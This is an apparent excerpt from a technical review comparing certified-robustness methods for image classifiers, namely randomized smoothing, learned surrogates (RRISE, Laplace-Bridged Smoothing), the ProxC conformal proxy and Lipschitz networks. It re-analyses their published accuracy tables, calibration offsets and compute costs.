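| Laplace-Bridged Smoothing | without noise | 85.4% | 81.1% | 75.2% | 0.7 s |

On ImageNet, Lin and colleagues report 67.0% accuracy at radius 0 for their method, compared with 56.5% for sampling from a noise-trained network. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a single-board computer, their method took 1.4 seconds per image with one network, while sampling took 691 seconds.

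The radius is an approximation, not a proven lower bound. The method approximates the network as linear and then treats its output scores as Gaussian, accounting for both the input noise and uncertainty in the last layer's weights. It then replaces the class probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of probabilities that sum to 1. The Clopper–Pearson bound uses 100,000 draws from this distribution and a failure level of 0.001, which the algorithm halves to 0.0005. No failure level accounts for the difference between these draws and the base classifier's real votes.

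Lin and colleagues offer two theoretical results. The first, a proposition, gives the mean and spread of the Gaussian but doesn't bound the error of the linear approximation. That approximation assumes small noise, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of about 28. The second, a theorem, bounds how far the Dirichlet distribution is from the Gaussian when the spread of the scores is small. The bound contains an unspecified constant, and the method doesn't subtract anything from the estimated p_A to allow for it. The proof assumes that the Dirichlet distribution matches both the means and the covariances, but a Dirichlet distribution has only one parameter per class, which is generally too few to match both.

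A certificate at radius 0 means that the base classifier returns the stated class on more than half of an image's noisy copies. Lin and colleagues' method, Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, issues such certificates with the correct class for 85.4% of the images. Sampling the networks trained without noise certified a majority for the correct class on only 8.4%. With 100,000 samples, it can miss a majority only if that majority is smaller than about 50.5%. If both results come from the same network, as the description of the experiment suggests, most of the Laplace-Bridged certificates are false. At radius 1.0, a certificate requires p_A to be at least 0.977. Laplace-Bridged Smoothing finds this for three-quarters of the images, and sampling finds it for none.

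The theorem of Cohen and colleagues applies to one fixed function that receives noisy inputs. Here the linear function changes whenever the input moves, so the theorem does not make the radius a certificate even for a different smoothed classifier built from the linear approximations.

Training networks on noise raises the accuracy of sampling from 8.4% to 63.4%, because the votes become more stable. Lin and colleagues report that it slightly lowers the accuracy of their own method, which they attribute to less separation between the classes' scores. A method that tracked the votes would have improved as well. The approximation may nevertheless be better on these networks, and comparing its p_A with real votes on each image would test this.

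With noise training, Accelerated Smoothing certifies 30.4% of images at radius 1.0 in the same table, whereas the Monte Carlo sampling it imitates certifies 21.8%. Bhardwaj and colleagues had found almost equal figures at this noise level. Imitating the sampling can't make the smoothed classifier more robust, so the extra 8.6 percentage points probably come from radii that are too large.

### The design of the RRISE trial

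Park and colleagues ran a more careful trial in June 2026. Their surrogate, RRISE, starts as a copy of the base classifier, and training changes only its last layer. The training loss is cross-entropy, which is large when the surrogate gives little probability to classes that received many votes.

Park and colleagues used four datasets, each with a different type of network: FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing in ten classes), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet (reduced photographs in 200 classes). They certified at a noise level of σ = 0.25 on FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, and σ = 0.10 on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The base classifiers had been trained with at least twice as much noise, so the certification noise probably changed relatively few of their classifications. This makes the vote shares easier to predict from a clean image. A surrogate might do worse at σ = 0.5 or 1.0, which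 they did not test.

They compared RRISE with four baselines:

- ordinary sampling with a fixed number of votes;
- sampling with a budget that depends on a pilot vote for each input;
- sampling that stops when more votes seem unlikely to increase the radius much;
- a surrogate trained as in Accelerated Smoothing, with Jensen–Shannon divergence (another measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities) as its loss.

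In the main comparison, the sampling methods use up to 10,000 votes per test input, and the surrogates use 10,000 votes per training image. The failure level is 0.25 throughout.

The design has several strengths. All methods use the same base classifier, test images and way of adding noise. The Accelerated Smoothing surrogate had no calibration, so Park and colleagues applied theirs to it. They repeated the runs with three random seeds and published detailed ablations (experiments that change one design choice at a time), including some that weaken their headline claims.

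The seeds vary the noise and the surrogate training, but each dataset has only one trained base classifier, so the small standard deviations don't include variation between base classifiers. Since the network type and sometimes the noise level change with the dataset, the trial can't show whether a poor result on CIFAR-100 comes from the images or the network.

### Results at radius 0

The main results are certified accuracies at radius 0. The table adds the smallest budget from the ablations.

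| Method | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, 10,000 votes | 87.63% | 70.88% | 34.75% | 27.98% |
| Sampling, 500 votes | 87.65% | 70.98% | 34.83% | 27.96% |
| Input-specific budgets | 87.61% | 70.87% | 34.82% | 28.02% |
| Early stopping | 87.64% | 70.87% | 34.78% | 27.94% |
| RRISE, 10,000 votes per training image | 87.44% | 70.26% | 33.91% | 27.43% |
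| RRISE, 500 votes per training image | 87.51% | 70.38% | 33.81% | 27.33% |
| Jensen–Shannon surrogate | 87.50% | 72.79% | 17.76% | 22.37% |

RRISE is within 0.84 points of sampling on every dataset. Park and colleagues conclude that it preserves the accuracy of sampling while replacing 10,000 runs with one.

Sampling with 500 votes also beats RRISE on all four datasets, so most of the 10,000 votes were unnecessary for this measure. At comparable accuracy, the surrogate saves at most 500 runs per input. The saving may be far smaller, because 500 was the smallest budget Park and colleagues tried, and three unanimous votes are enough for a positive radius at α = 0.25.

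The number of votes matters much more at larger radii, but the published tables give certified accuracy only at radius 0. The offset caps the radius that the surrogate can certify. On CIFAR-100 the offset is 0.16, which limits the radius to 0.099, so RRISE's certified accuracy at radius 0.1 would be zero. Sampling with 500 votes can certify up to 0.277 at the same failure level, and eight unanimous votes are enough to match the surrogate's maximum. On CIFAR-10, where the offset is 0.02, matching the surrogate's maximum takes 69 unanimous votes.

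Park and colleagues report how radii are distributed for borderline inputs, those whose lower bound on p_A is between 0.5 and 0.75. The average radius in this group is the same for RRISE and sampling to two decimal places, which they take as evidence that calibration does not inflate radii. This evidence is weak because the definition of the group nearly fixes the average. If the bounds are spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.75, the average radius is 0.32σ, which gives 0.08 for the first two datasets and 0.03 for the others, exactly the published values. A surrogate that assigned these bounds to the wrong images would get the same averages.

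### What happens at stricter failure levels

The choice of 0.25 strongly affects the surrogate. Park and colleagues also calibrated it at three stricter levels, with the following offsets.

| Dataset | Offset at 0.25 | At 0.10 | At 0.05 | At 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.66 |

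At a failure level of 0.25, calibration hardly changes the surrogate on the two easier datasets, because it can exclude the worst quarter of the prediction errors and most of the rest are small or conservative. A surrogate as unreliable as those in Accelerated Smoothing might pass at this level with little or no correction.

The stricter offsets also show how large the ignored errors are. On CIFAR-10, the surrogate's prediction exceeds the sampled lower bound by more than 0.14 on about 10% of images and by more than 0.40 on about 1%, but the main comparison subtracts only 0.02. On CIFAR-100, the excess is above 0.57 on about 5% of images. The surrogate's class received less than 45% of the votes on these images, so if the surrogate predicts more than 0.66, it certifies a class that has no majority.

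Because a certificate requires the prediction minus the offset to exceed 1/2, an offset of 0.5 or more rules out every certificate. On CIFAR-100, the offset is that large at failure levels of 0.05 and 0.01. Yet Park and colleagues' tables list a certified accuracy of 33.91% for CIFAR-100 at all four failure levels. Certified accuracy is also the same at every level on each of the other datasets.

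The column therefore appears to leave out the offset. It probably records how often the surrogate predicts the correct label, although Park and colleagues define certified accuracy as requiring a bound above 1/2. This is an inference from their tables. They do not appear to have posted a revised version.

For some settings, the missing figures can be calculated from the tables' other columns. If the offset is above 0.25, no lower bound can reach 0.75, so every certified image falls in the borderline group. The certified accuracy at radius 0 is then the size of this group multiplied by the share of its labels that are correct, both of which the tables give. On CIFAR-10 at level 0.01, for example, 65.26% of the images are in the group and 84.12% of these have the correct label, so the certified accuracy is 54.9%.

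| Dataset | Failure level | Published certified accuracy | Certified accuracy with the offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 0.01 | 87.44% | 84.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 70.26% | 54.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.10 | 33.91% | 23.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.05 or 0.01 | 33.91% | 0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.10 | 27.43% | 22.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.05 | 27.43% | 19.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.01 | 27.43% | 0% |

Sampling loses far less than the surrogate when α becomes stricter. With 10,000 votes, reducing α from 0.25 to 0.01 lowers the bound near 1/2 by about 0.008. Judging by the number of borderline images, this would lower sampling's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 0.2 points, while the surrogate loses around 15. At α = 0.01, the surrogate can certify a radius of at most 0.063 on CIFAR-10, and sampling can certify up to 0.83. The surrogate's guarantee is still only marginal, and 0.01 is ten times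 looser than the usual 0.001.

Park and colleagues could have published the stricter comparison without extra computation, because they first computed the sampling certificates at α = 0.001. They saved the vote counts and then recomputed the bounds at 0.25 to match the surrogates.

### How much the main comparison overstates

The same omission affects the headline results at 0.25, though by less. For CIFAR-100, the tables give a lower limit on RRISE's true certified accuracy. With an offset of 0.16, the borderline group contains images with raw predictions between 0.66 and 0.91. Correctly labelled images in this group make up 5.1% of the test set. Another 23.6% are correct and have raw predictions above 0.94, since these are the images that keep their certificates at level 0.10. The true certified accuracy is therefore at least 28.7% and at most 33.9%, so the gap to sampling could be as large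 as 6 points instead of 0.84.

Adding the two groups together, regardless of label, shows that RRISE certifies at least 67% of the CIFAR-100 images at level 0.25. The earlier bound, which relied on the published accuracy, was 53%. The higher figure lowers the upper bound on the share of certified images with false certificates from 47% to 37%, which is still high. At most 33.9% of the test images are given the correct label, so at least half of the certified images are given the wrong one.

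The sampling results may also omit the threshold of 1/2, though the evidence is weaker. At α = 0.25, a certificate requires 259 of 500 votes (51.8%) but only 5,035 of 10,000 (50.35%). Some images have vote shares between these two percentages and should lose their certificates at the smaller budget. About 7% of the CIFAR-10 test set has a correct label and a bound between 0.5 and 0.75, so accuracy should fall by around 0.4 points. The published accuracy instead rises by 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.06 or less across seeds. The other datasets don't show the expected fall either. If both sets of results omit the threshold, the headline comparison is between the ordinary accuracies of two classifiers.

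This would also explain why the Jensen–Shannon surrogate can beat sampling on CIFAR-10 in the table, scoring 72.79% against 70.88%. A surrogate can predict the true label more often than the smoothed classifier it approximates only if the two disagree on some images. Any certificate the surrogate issues for those images is false, because a certificate is a claim that the smoothed classifier returns the surrogate's class.

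### The rival surrogate's starting weights

Park and colleagues report that RRISE has 1.23 to 1.91 times the certified accuracy of the Jensen–Shannon surrogate on the two harder datasets. They attribute the difference largely to the loss function. The vote shares are noisy because they come from a finite sample. Cross-entropy still gives the correct training signal on average, while Jensen–Shannon divergence gives a slightly biased one.

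In the main comparison, the two methods differ in initialization as well as loss. RRISE starts from the trained base classifier, while the rival starts from random weights, as in its original version. The ablations separate these two differences. The published accuracies, given below, seem to omit the offset.

| Loss and layers trained | Starting weights | CIFAR-100 accuracy | Offset | Tiny ImageNet accuracy | Offset |
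|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, last layer (main RRISE version) | base classifier | 33.91% | 0.16 | 27.43% | 0.10 |
| Cross-entropy, all layers | base classifier | 35.80% | 0.00 | 27.87% | 0.01 |
| Cross-entropy, all layers | random | 24.21% | 0.73 | 24.71% | 0.57 |
| Jensen–Shannon | base classifier | 40.04% | 0.42 | 29.06% | 0.23 |
| Jensen–Shannon | random | 17.76% | 0.98 | 22.37% | 0.65 |

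The starting weights affect the results more than the loss does. When RRISE starts from random weights, its offset is also above 0.5 on both datasets, and it certifies nothing. Starting the rival method from the base classifier more than doubles its accuracy on CIFAR-100, making it more accurate than every version of RRISE.

The budget ablation is also evidence against biased training as the main cause. The bias comes from noise in the vote shares, so it should shrink as the number of votes grows. But the randomly initialized rival's score on CIFAR-100 barely changes, from 17.97% with 500 votes per training image to 17.76% with 10,000.

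RRISE still outperforms its rival once the offset is included. By the calculation above, the rival's offset of 0.42 reduces its certified accuracy from 40.04% to 22.2%, while the main RRISE version reaches at least 28.7%. On CIFAR-10, an offset of 0.28 reduces the randomly started rival's certified accuracy from the published 72.79% to 57.3%. Two-thirds of the test images fall in the rival's borderline group, which Park and colleagues attribute to biased training. A simpler explanation is that no image can have a bound above 0.72 with this offset.

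Cross-entropy may therefore produce more reliable probabilities even though it gives lower label accuracy. However, Park and colleagues also used a different rule to choose the training epoch for each surrogate. For RRISE they took the epoch with the smallest error in the predicted probability, and for the rival the one with the best certified performance on validation data before calibration. On CIFAR-100, this second rule picked the first epoch. Choosing the rival's epoch by probability error instead might have reduced the rival's offset.

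The best RRISE version in these tables trains all layers from the base classifier, but the headline results use a different version. It is more accurate than the main version on every dataset, and its offset at level 0.25 is never larger. On CIFAR-100 the offset drops from 0.16 to zero, which removes the ceiling of 0.099 on the radius. Park and colleagues do not report this version's offsets at stricter levels, so it is unknown whether it would avoid the collapse at 0.05 and 0.01.

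### Other choices in the comparison

Two of the sampling baselines take statistical shortcuts that weaken their guarantees and slightly favour sampling. Ordinary sampling uses the same votes to choose the class and to bound its probability. The early-stopping baseline checks the votes up to ten times but reports a bound that is valid only for a single check. Park and colleagues say Voráček's work inspired this baseline, but it doesn't use Voráček's confidence sequences.

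Other settings make sampling appear to need more votes than it does. The baseline with input-specific budgets is set to keep the loss of radius within 1%, and the early-stopping baseline uses a similar tolerance. On CIFAR-10, they use an average of 5,883 and 7,281 votes per image, respectively. With a tolerance of 5%, these averages fall to 2,373 and 2,758, and the published accuracy changes by less than 0.1 points. Park and colleagues credit the input-specific rule to Seferis and colleagues, but its pilot sample and precomputed budgets closely resemble the method of Chen and colleagues.

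Park and colleagues do not report the surrogate's failure rate in any of their tables. They have vote counts from 10,000 votes per test image, so they could count how often the surrogate's calibrated probability exceeds the p_A estimated by sampling, leaving out the tenth of the test set that they used for calibration. They could also measure the size of the excess and how often it occurs among certified images. This would test the surrogate's radii directly, as Bhardwaj and colleagues did for theirs in 2024.

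## A trial across different guarantees: calibrated proxies, smoothing and deterministic certificates

The surrogate trials compared two ways of finding the same radius. Zargarbashi and colleagues published a wider comparison of their calibrated proxy, ProxC, with ordinary smoothing and with networks that have bounded sensitivity, although the three methods give different kinds of guarantee.

### Conformal risk control

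ProxC finds its threshold by conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) developed in *Conformal Risk Control* to limit an average loss. In one of their examples, a network marks polyps in images of the gut. Lowering the threshold makes the network mark more pixels and so miss fewer polyp pixels. With 1,000 calibration images and a target miss rate of 10%, the network missed 9.87% of polyp pixels on average over 1,000 random splits of the data, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points.

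The rule needs a loss that can only fall as the setting becomes more cautious. Suppose there are M calibration inputs with losses L₁ to L_M, and that no loss can exceed B. The user picks the least cautious setting for which

(L₁ + … + L_M + B) / (M + 1) ≤ α.

The proof first assumes that the user also knows the loss of the new input and picks the least cautious setting at which all M + 1 losses average at most α. Under exchangeability, the new input is equally likely to be any of the M + 1, so its expected loss at that setting is at most α. In practice, the user does not know the new loss and uses the maximum, B, instead. This can only make the setting more cautious, which cannot increase the loss. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) separates two steps in this proof. A monotone loss makes the chosen setting stable when one input is left out, and this stability limits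 the risk. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without monotonicity, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B.

In ProxC, the loss is 1 if an input passes the proxy but fails the full certificate, and 0 otherwise. Raising the threshold can only reduce the set of inputs that pass the proxy, so the loss is monotone.

### How ProxC sets its threshold

The steps below use α = 5%, σ = 0.5, a radius of r = 0.25 and 500 calibration inputs.

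1. Lower the target from α to α_r = Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ), to leave room for an attack. Here Φ⁻¹(0.05) is −1.645 and r/σ is 0.5, so α_r = Φ(−2.145), or 1.6%.
2. Run the full smoothing certificate at radius r on every calibration input. Inputs that it certifies get a loss of 0 whatever the threshold.
3. Add one draw of noise to each remaining input, run the classifier once, and record the score of the input's predicted class.
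4. Choose the lowest threshold at which (1 + number of refused inputs that the proxy approves) / (M + 1) is at most α_r.
5. For a new input, take the label from a vote over 50 noisy copies, then run the classifier on one more noisy copy and approve the label if its score is above the threshold.

With 500 calibration inputs, step 4 lets the proxy approve at most seven that the full certificate refuses, because 8/501 is just below 1.6%. On CIFAR-10, the full certificate refuses about 195 of 500 images at this radius, so the threshold is the eighth-highest score among those 195. The method needs at least 62 calibration inputs, because 1/(M + 1) must not exceed α_r even when the proxy approves none of the refused inputs.

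The correction in step 1 comes from the smoothing theorem. For one clean input, let β be the probability over the noise that the proxy approves it. If an attacker moves the input by at most r, this probability rises to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(β) + r/σ). Calibration limits only the average of β over refused inputs. But the formula is concave in β, so the average of the raised probabilities is at most the formula's value at the average β. Applying the formula to α_r gives exactly α. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025) had used the same argument for prediction sets in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*. They warn that the guarantee for attacked inputs holds only on average over the noise, and that an attacker can break it if the noise is fixed.

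The limit is conservative for two reasons. The full certificate rejects some inputs that no attacker could flip, and the proof counts all of them as vulnerable. The proof also allows the attacker to use one perturbation to flip the label and another to gain approval, although a real attack needs a single perturbation that does both.

The proof also has a gap in the other direction, because it assumes that no attack within r can change the label if the full certificate covers the clean input. This is true of the class the smoothed classifier predicts, but not of a label chosen by 50 votes. At r = 0.25, a certificate requires a top-class probability of at least 0.69, which an attack may lower to just over one half. The 50 votes can then pick the runner-up almost half the time. Smoothing avoids this because it confirms that the label has a majority at the input it receives. It is unclear how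 much the gap matters in ProxC, since the proxy must also give the wrong label a high score on a separate noisy copy.

### Results on ImageNet

The main results are for the ResNet-50 that Cohen and colleagues trained with noise at σ = 0.5. Smoothing used 50 votes for the label and 1,950 for the certificate. The proxy used 200 to 500 calibration images, and the whole experiment used 2,048 images.

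| Radius | Corrected target α_r | Certified ratio, smoothing | Certified ratio, ProxC | Certified accuracy, smoothing | Certified accuracy, ProxC | Measured risk, ProxC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00% | 78.79% | 72.88% | 60.00% | 56.78% | 4.17% |
| 0.14 | 2.71% | 70.06% | 56.11% | 56.08% | 48.53% | 2.29% |
| 0.25 | 1.60% | 64.91% | 46.29% | 53.61% | 41.70% | 1.25% |
| 0.5 | 0.41% | 54.65% | 29.01% | 47.62% | 28.04% | 0.26% |
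| 0.75 | 0.08% | 45.54% | none | 41.12% | none | none |

The gap in certified ratio grows from 6 points at radius 0 to 14 at 0.14 and 26 at 0.5. The base classifier is the same throughout, so the gap grows mainly because the target shrinks. At radius 0.5, the proxy may approve a refused image only about once in every 250 images, so its threshold must be very high.

The measured risk is the share of all images that the proxy approved and the full certificate refused. The results for fallback mode, in which the full certificate checks whatever the proxy rejects, confirm this. At radius 0.14, the fallback certifies 72.35% of images, 2.29 points more than the full certificate alone, and this difference equals the reported risk. Because the risk counts disagreements with the full certificate, some of those approvals may be harmless. The images are clean, so the risk should be compared with α_r,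 which is 2.71% here, rather than with 5%. The measured 2.29% is below that target but close to it.

At radius 0.75, calibration fails because the calibration set is too small. A target of 0.08% needs about 1,200 inputs, and the experiments had at most 500. With 500 inputs, α = 5% and σ = 0.5, no classifier could get an approval at any radius above about 0.62. In a table for attacked CIFAR-10 images, Zargarbashi and colleagues attribute the failure at 0.75 to the difficulty of the perturbed problem, but the size of the calibration set can be enough to cause it.

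A variant called ProxC-H gets past this limit with heavier calibration, drawing up to 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration input. It estimates each refused input's own approval probability, raises it by the most an attack could add, and averages the results. This gives a tighter bound than correcting the average, because most approval probabilities are close to 0 or 1 and an attack changes those relatively little. Zargarbashi and colleagues tested ProxC-H on a larger pipeline, where a diffusion model removes the noise before a vision transformer classifies the image. At radius 0.38, the certified ratio was 56.0% for ProxC-H, 47.6% for ProxC and 73.4% for full smoothing. At 0.75, ProxC-H certified 38.9%.

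Calibration needs many noisy copies because the upper confidence limit on an input's approval probability is above zero even when the proxy approves none of its copies. With 400 calibration inputs and 1,000 copies each, that limit is about 1.3%, and an attack at radius 0.75 could raise it to 23%. The full certificate refuses about 40% of images at this radius, so the average risk would be at least 9% however high the threshold. With 5,000 copies, this minimum falls to about 4%. This agrees with the published results, in which calibration at 0.75 failed with 1,000 and 2,500 copies and succeeded with 5,000.

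### How much the calibration set matters

In another experiment, Zargarbashi and colleagues ran the full certificate once on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. For each calibration size, they then drew 500 random calibration sets and tested on the remaining images. The table gives the mean risk and its standard deviation, in percent.

| Calibration inputs | r = 0.12, target 2.97 | r = 0.25, target 1.60 | r = 0.5, target 0.41 |
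|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.99 ± 1.92 | impossible | impossible |
| 100 | 2.91 ± 1.68 | 0.99 ± 0.97 | impossible |
| 200 | 2.43 ± 1.05 | 1.53 ± 0.88 | impossible |
| 500 | 2.80 ± 0.76 | 1.58 ± 0.61 | 0.41 ± 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 2.90 ± 0.57 | 1.50 ± 0.41 | 0.40 ± 0.22 |
| 5,000 | 2.96 ± 0.34 | 1.59 ± 0.26 | 0.41 ± 0.13 |

The means match the theory's predictions. For example, with 100 inputs at radius 0.25, the rule allows no approvals of refused images, so the expected risk is 1/101, or 0.99%. This agreement is good evidence, of a kind the surrogate trials lack, that the calibration is correct on clean images.

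The spread matters in practice because a user draws only one calibration set. At radius 0.5 with 500 inputs, the rule allows a single approval of a refused image. Coverage follows a Beta distribution, so about one calibration set in twelve then gives a clean risk of more than 0.82%, twice the target. Under the smoothing formula, an attack could raise 0.82% to about 8%, above the nominal 5%.

The certified ratio levels off sooner. At radius 0.12, it was 47.0% with 500 inputs and 48.1% with 5,000, so a larger calibration set mainly improves reliability.

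### Tests on attacked images

Zargarbashi and colleagues tested the guarantee under attack by perturbing CIFAR-10 images with PGD-RS, which is meant to break randomized smoothing. The risk stayed far below 5%. At radius 0.25 the proxy approved 27.78% of the attacked images with a risk of 0.26%, and at radius 0.5 it approved 10.50% with a risk of 0.09%. These are averages over only two calibration runs.

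The risk was lower on attacked images than on clean ones, where it was 1.2% at radius 0.25 and 0.6% at radius 0.5 in a separate CIFAR-10 run. An attack that exploited the proxy would have raised the risk. PGD-RS probably lowers it because pushing an image towards a class boundary also makes the classifier less confident, and the proxy then rejects the image. A stronger test would search for a perturbation that changes the label and also makes the classifier confident in the new one. The results are compatible with the guarantee, but they are weak evidence of how close a determined attacker could come to 5%.

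### Uneven risk between classes

The 5% limit applies to the average risk over inputs, and Zargarbashi and colleagues report how the risk is distributed. The table shows their results for some CIFAR-10 classes at radius 0.12, averaged over 500 calibration sets of 500 images each.

| Class | Risk, as a share of all images in the class | Certified ratio | Share of approvals that the full certificate refuses |
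|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 3.46% | 62.1% | 5.6% |
| Ship | 2.51% | 66.0% | 3.8% |
| Cat | 2.75% | 23.0% | 12.0% |
| Deer | 3.16% | 25.4% | 12.4% |
| All ten classes | 2.80% | 47.0% | 5.95% |

Trucks have the highest risk per image because the proxy approves so many of them. Someone who acts on approvals needs the last column, which shows the share of approvals that are unsupported and is worst for cats and deer. The risk per image for cats is slightly below average, but about one in eight cat approvals is unsupported because the proxy approves few cats. Four of the ten classes exceed the corrected target of 2.97%.

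The unsupported approvals also cluster just above the threshold. Images with scores between 0.66 and 0.88 had a risk of 10% to 11%, while the highest-scoring tenth had a risk of 0.1%. A user could avoid many of these approvals by running the full certificate on images with scores in the 0.66 to 0.88 range.

On ImageNet, the hundred worst classes had a risk of 4.28% at radius 0.12 and 1.68% at radius 0.5, the latter about four times its target. Picking the worst classes after seeing the results exaggerates these figures, since some classes will look bad by chance.

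### Smoothing with the same 51 runs

The ImageNet table compares smoothing at 99.9% confidence for each input with a proxy at 5% average risk. Smoothing also uses 2,000 runs per image, while the proxy uses 51. A reader cannot tell how much of the reduction in runs comes from the proxy and how much from accepting a higher failure level. The comparison lacks an arm for ordinary smoothing with 51 runs per image and a 5% failure level for each input.

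Such an arm can certify surprisingly large radii. If all 51 votes agree, the Clopper–Pearson bound is 0.05^(1/51), or 0.943, and the radius is 1.58σ. At σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.79, larger than the radius at which ProxC's calibration fails.

The same votes would also have to choose the label. The general remedy is to halve the failure level, which lowers the largest radius to 1.48σ, or 0.74. A yes/no decision at a fixed radius is affected much less. At radius 0.14, a certificate requires 38 of the 51 votes, and a class with a probability of one half or less has at most about a 0.0003 chance of getting that many. A rival class is therefore almost never certified by chance, and the total failure probability remains below 5%.

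The published ratios for full smoothing allow an estimate of what this arm would certify. With 1,950 votes at 99.9% confidence, an image needs a vote share of about 0.72 for radius 0.25 and about 0.87 for radius 0.5. The published ratios therefore imply that 64.91% of the images have at least the first share and 54.65% have at least the second. The estimates at 0.14 and 0.25 come from interpolating between these points and allowing for random variation in a 51-vote sample. For radius 0.5, the table gives only a lower limit, based on the 45.54% of images with vote shares of at least 0.95.

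| Radius | Votes needed out of 51 | Smoothing, 51 votes, 5% pointwise (estimate) | ProxC, 51 runs, 5% marginal | Smoothing, 1,950 certification votes, 0.1% pointwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 38 | 64% | 56.11% | 70.06% |
| 0.25 | 42 | 59% | 46.29% | 64.91% |
| 0.5 | 48 | at least 34% | 29.01% | 54.65% |

By these estimates, smoothing certifies more images than the proxy with the same number of runs and the same nominal failure level. It also gives a stronger guarantee and needs no calibration set. Even at a failure level of 0.1%, 51 votes should certify about 59% of the images at radius 0.14, slightly more than the proxy. The estimates assume that the full certificate bounds only the top class. They could be off by a percentage point or two, but the gaps at the 5% failure level are larger.

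Zargarbashi and colleagues plot smoothing's certified ratio against its sampling budget and conclude that the budget cannot be cut to an acceptable level. They give only one confidence level, 99.9%, when describing the set-up, and mention no test at a 5% failure level. They could add one without running the network again, because they stored its outputs on noisy copies of the inputs for reuse.

Two refinements from Voráček would strengthen smoothing further. At radius 0.14, the 38-vote rule fails with probability at most about 3.1%, which leaves part of the allowed 5% unused. The randomised Clopper–Pearson bound would use the rest by also accepting 37 votes about two-thirds of the time. The second refinement, early stopping, suits a yes/no decision like the proxy's when users want a strict failure level. On a CIFAR-10 classifier with σ = 1, the betting procedure needed an average of 531 votes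 to decide whether an image was robust at radius 0.5, compared with 1,976 for the earlier staged procedure.

The proxy has a clearer advantage when even 51 runs are too many. A variant called ProxC-A takes both the label and the approval from a single noisy copy. Smoothing cannot work with one vote. At a 5% failure level, it needs at least seven unanimous votes to certify radius 0.14. On attacked CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.25, ProxC-A approved 28.81%, about as many as ProxC. However, its label is random and can change between queries. The guarantee limits how often ProxC-A gives a label that differs from the clean prediction and approves it, so it does not certify one fixed prediction.

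In the text experiment, which sorts news articles into four topics, the two methods also cover different attacks. The full certificate covers any r edits to an article's words or word fragments, while the proxy's guarantee covers only r insertions. Covering only insertions is easier, but the proxy still approves less: 70.7% against the certificate's 89.3% for one insertion or edit, and 4.5% against 14.6% for five.

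### Deterministic certificates

Zargarbashi and colleagues also list published results for networks with bounded sensitivity. At radius 0.14 on ImageNet, certified accuracy is 41.2% for the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt and 35.0% for LiResNet, an older design. ProxC reaches 48.53% and full smoothing 56.08%. The summary table at the front of their paper includes LiResNet but not LipNeXt, which appears in a later table.

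They warn several times against reading these figures as a ranking. They say the results are not directly comparable because the deterministic guarantee holds at every input, the proxy's holds on average, and the architectures differ. They present the comparison as a trade-off between soundness, computation and the share of inputs certified. They also say that ProxC should approximate the full smoothing certificate, not beat it.

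Removing the proxy's unsupported approvals, which the full certificate would refuse, makes the comparison slightly fairer. Even if all of them had correct labels, the proxy's certified accuracy would fall from 48.53% to 46.24%, still 5 points above LipNeXt. Its lead on this network therefore does not depend on those approvals. However, a user cannot tell which approvals are unsupported without running the full certificate.

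Hu and colleagues use no artificially generated training images for their ImageNet results. An earlier network, BRONet, rises from 37.6% to 40.7% with such images, so training data can shift these figures by about 3 points. They also train a separate LipNeXt for each test radius. Ordinary accuracy is 57.0% for the radius 0.14 network and 41.0% for the radius 1 network, which has a certified accuracy of 22.4%. The smoothing results all come from one network, whose noise level of σ = 0.5 is higher than radius 0.14 requires. A lower σ would probably raise smoothing's accuracy at that radius, but it would make the proxy's target stricter. At σ = 0.25, the target falls from 2.7% to 1.4%.

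They also object to smoothing on principle. They consider it unsuitable for security-critical uses that need absolute guarantees, even with a false-certificate rate below 0.1%. A user who needs such guarantees would find a 5% average even less acceptable. For that user, the 41.2% is the highest figure available in this comparison, whatever the other methods score.

The ranking also depends on the dataset. Zargarbashi and colleagues compare with deterministic networks only on ImageNet, but both papers report CIFAR-10 results at similar radii. The table gives certified accuracy, with the radius in brackets.

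| Method | Small radius | Medium radius | Larger radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | 73.2% (0.14) | 58.8% (0.28) | 43.3% (0.42) |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.5 | 58.6% (0.12) | 53.0% (0.25) | 46.7% (0.38) |
| ProxC, α = 5% | 42.1% (0.12) | 27.7% (0.25) | 21.8% (0.38) |

Here the deterministic network beats the proxy by about 31 points at the smallest radius, even though it is tested at a slightly larger radius, and it needs only one run. It also beats full smoothing at the two smaller radii. Part of its lead comes from the age and training noise of the smoothed network, a ResNet-110 from 2019. Full smoothing does better at the largest radius, which fits what Cullen and colleagues observed: deterministic networks often certify smaller radii than smoothing, though they can be ten times faster.

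## Cost accounts: test-time runs, one-off runs and break-even

RRISE and LipNeXt each certify an input with a single run, so no method can use fewer test-time runs. A full comparison also includes the computation needed to prepare each method.

### The ledger

This section measures compute in runs, where one run is the network processing one image. Training takes more compute per image because it also includes a backward pass through the layers to adjust the weights. By a common convention, the backward pass counts as two runs, so one training step counts as three runs per image. The table lists the compute each method uses.

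| Entry | Sampling (CERTIFY) | RRISE | ProxC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label, per input | 100 | 1, which also gives the certificate | 50 |
| Certificate, per input | 100,000 | none beyond the label | 1 |
| Training targets | none | 10,000 per training image | none |
| Surrogate training | none | 3 per image and epoch | none |
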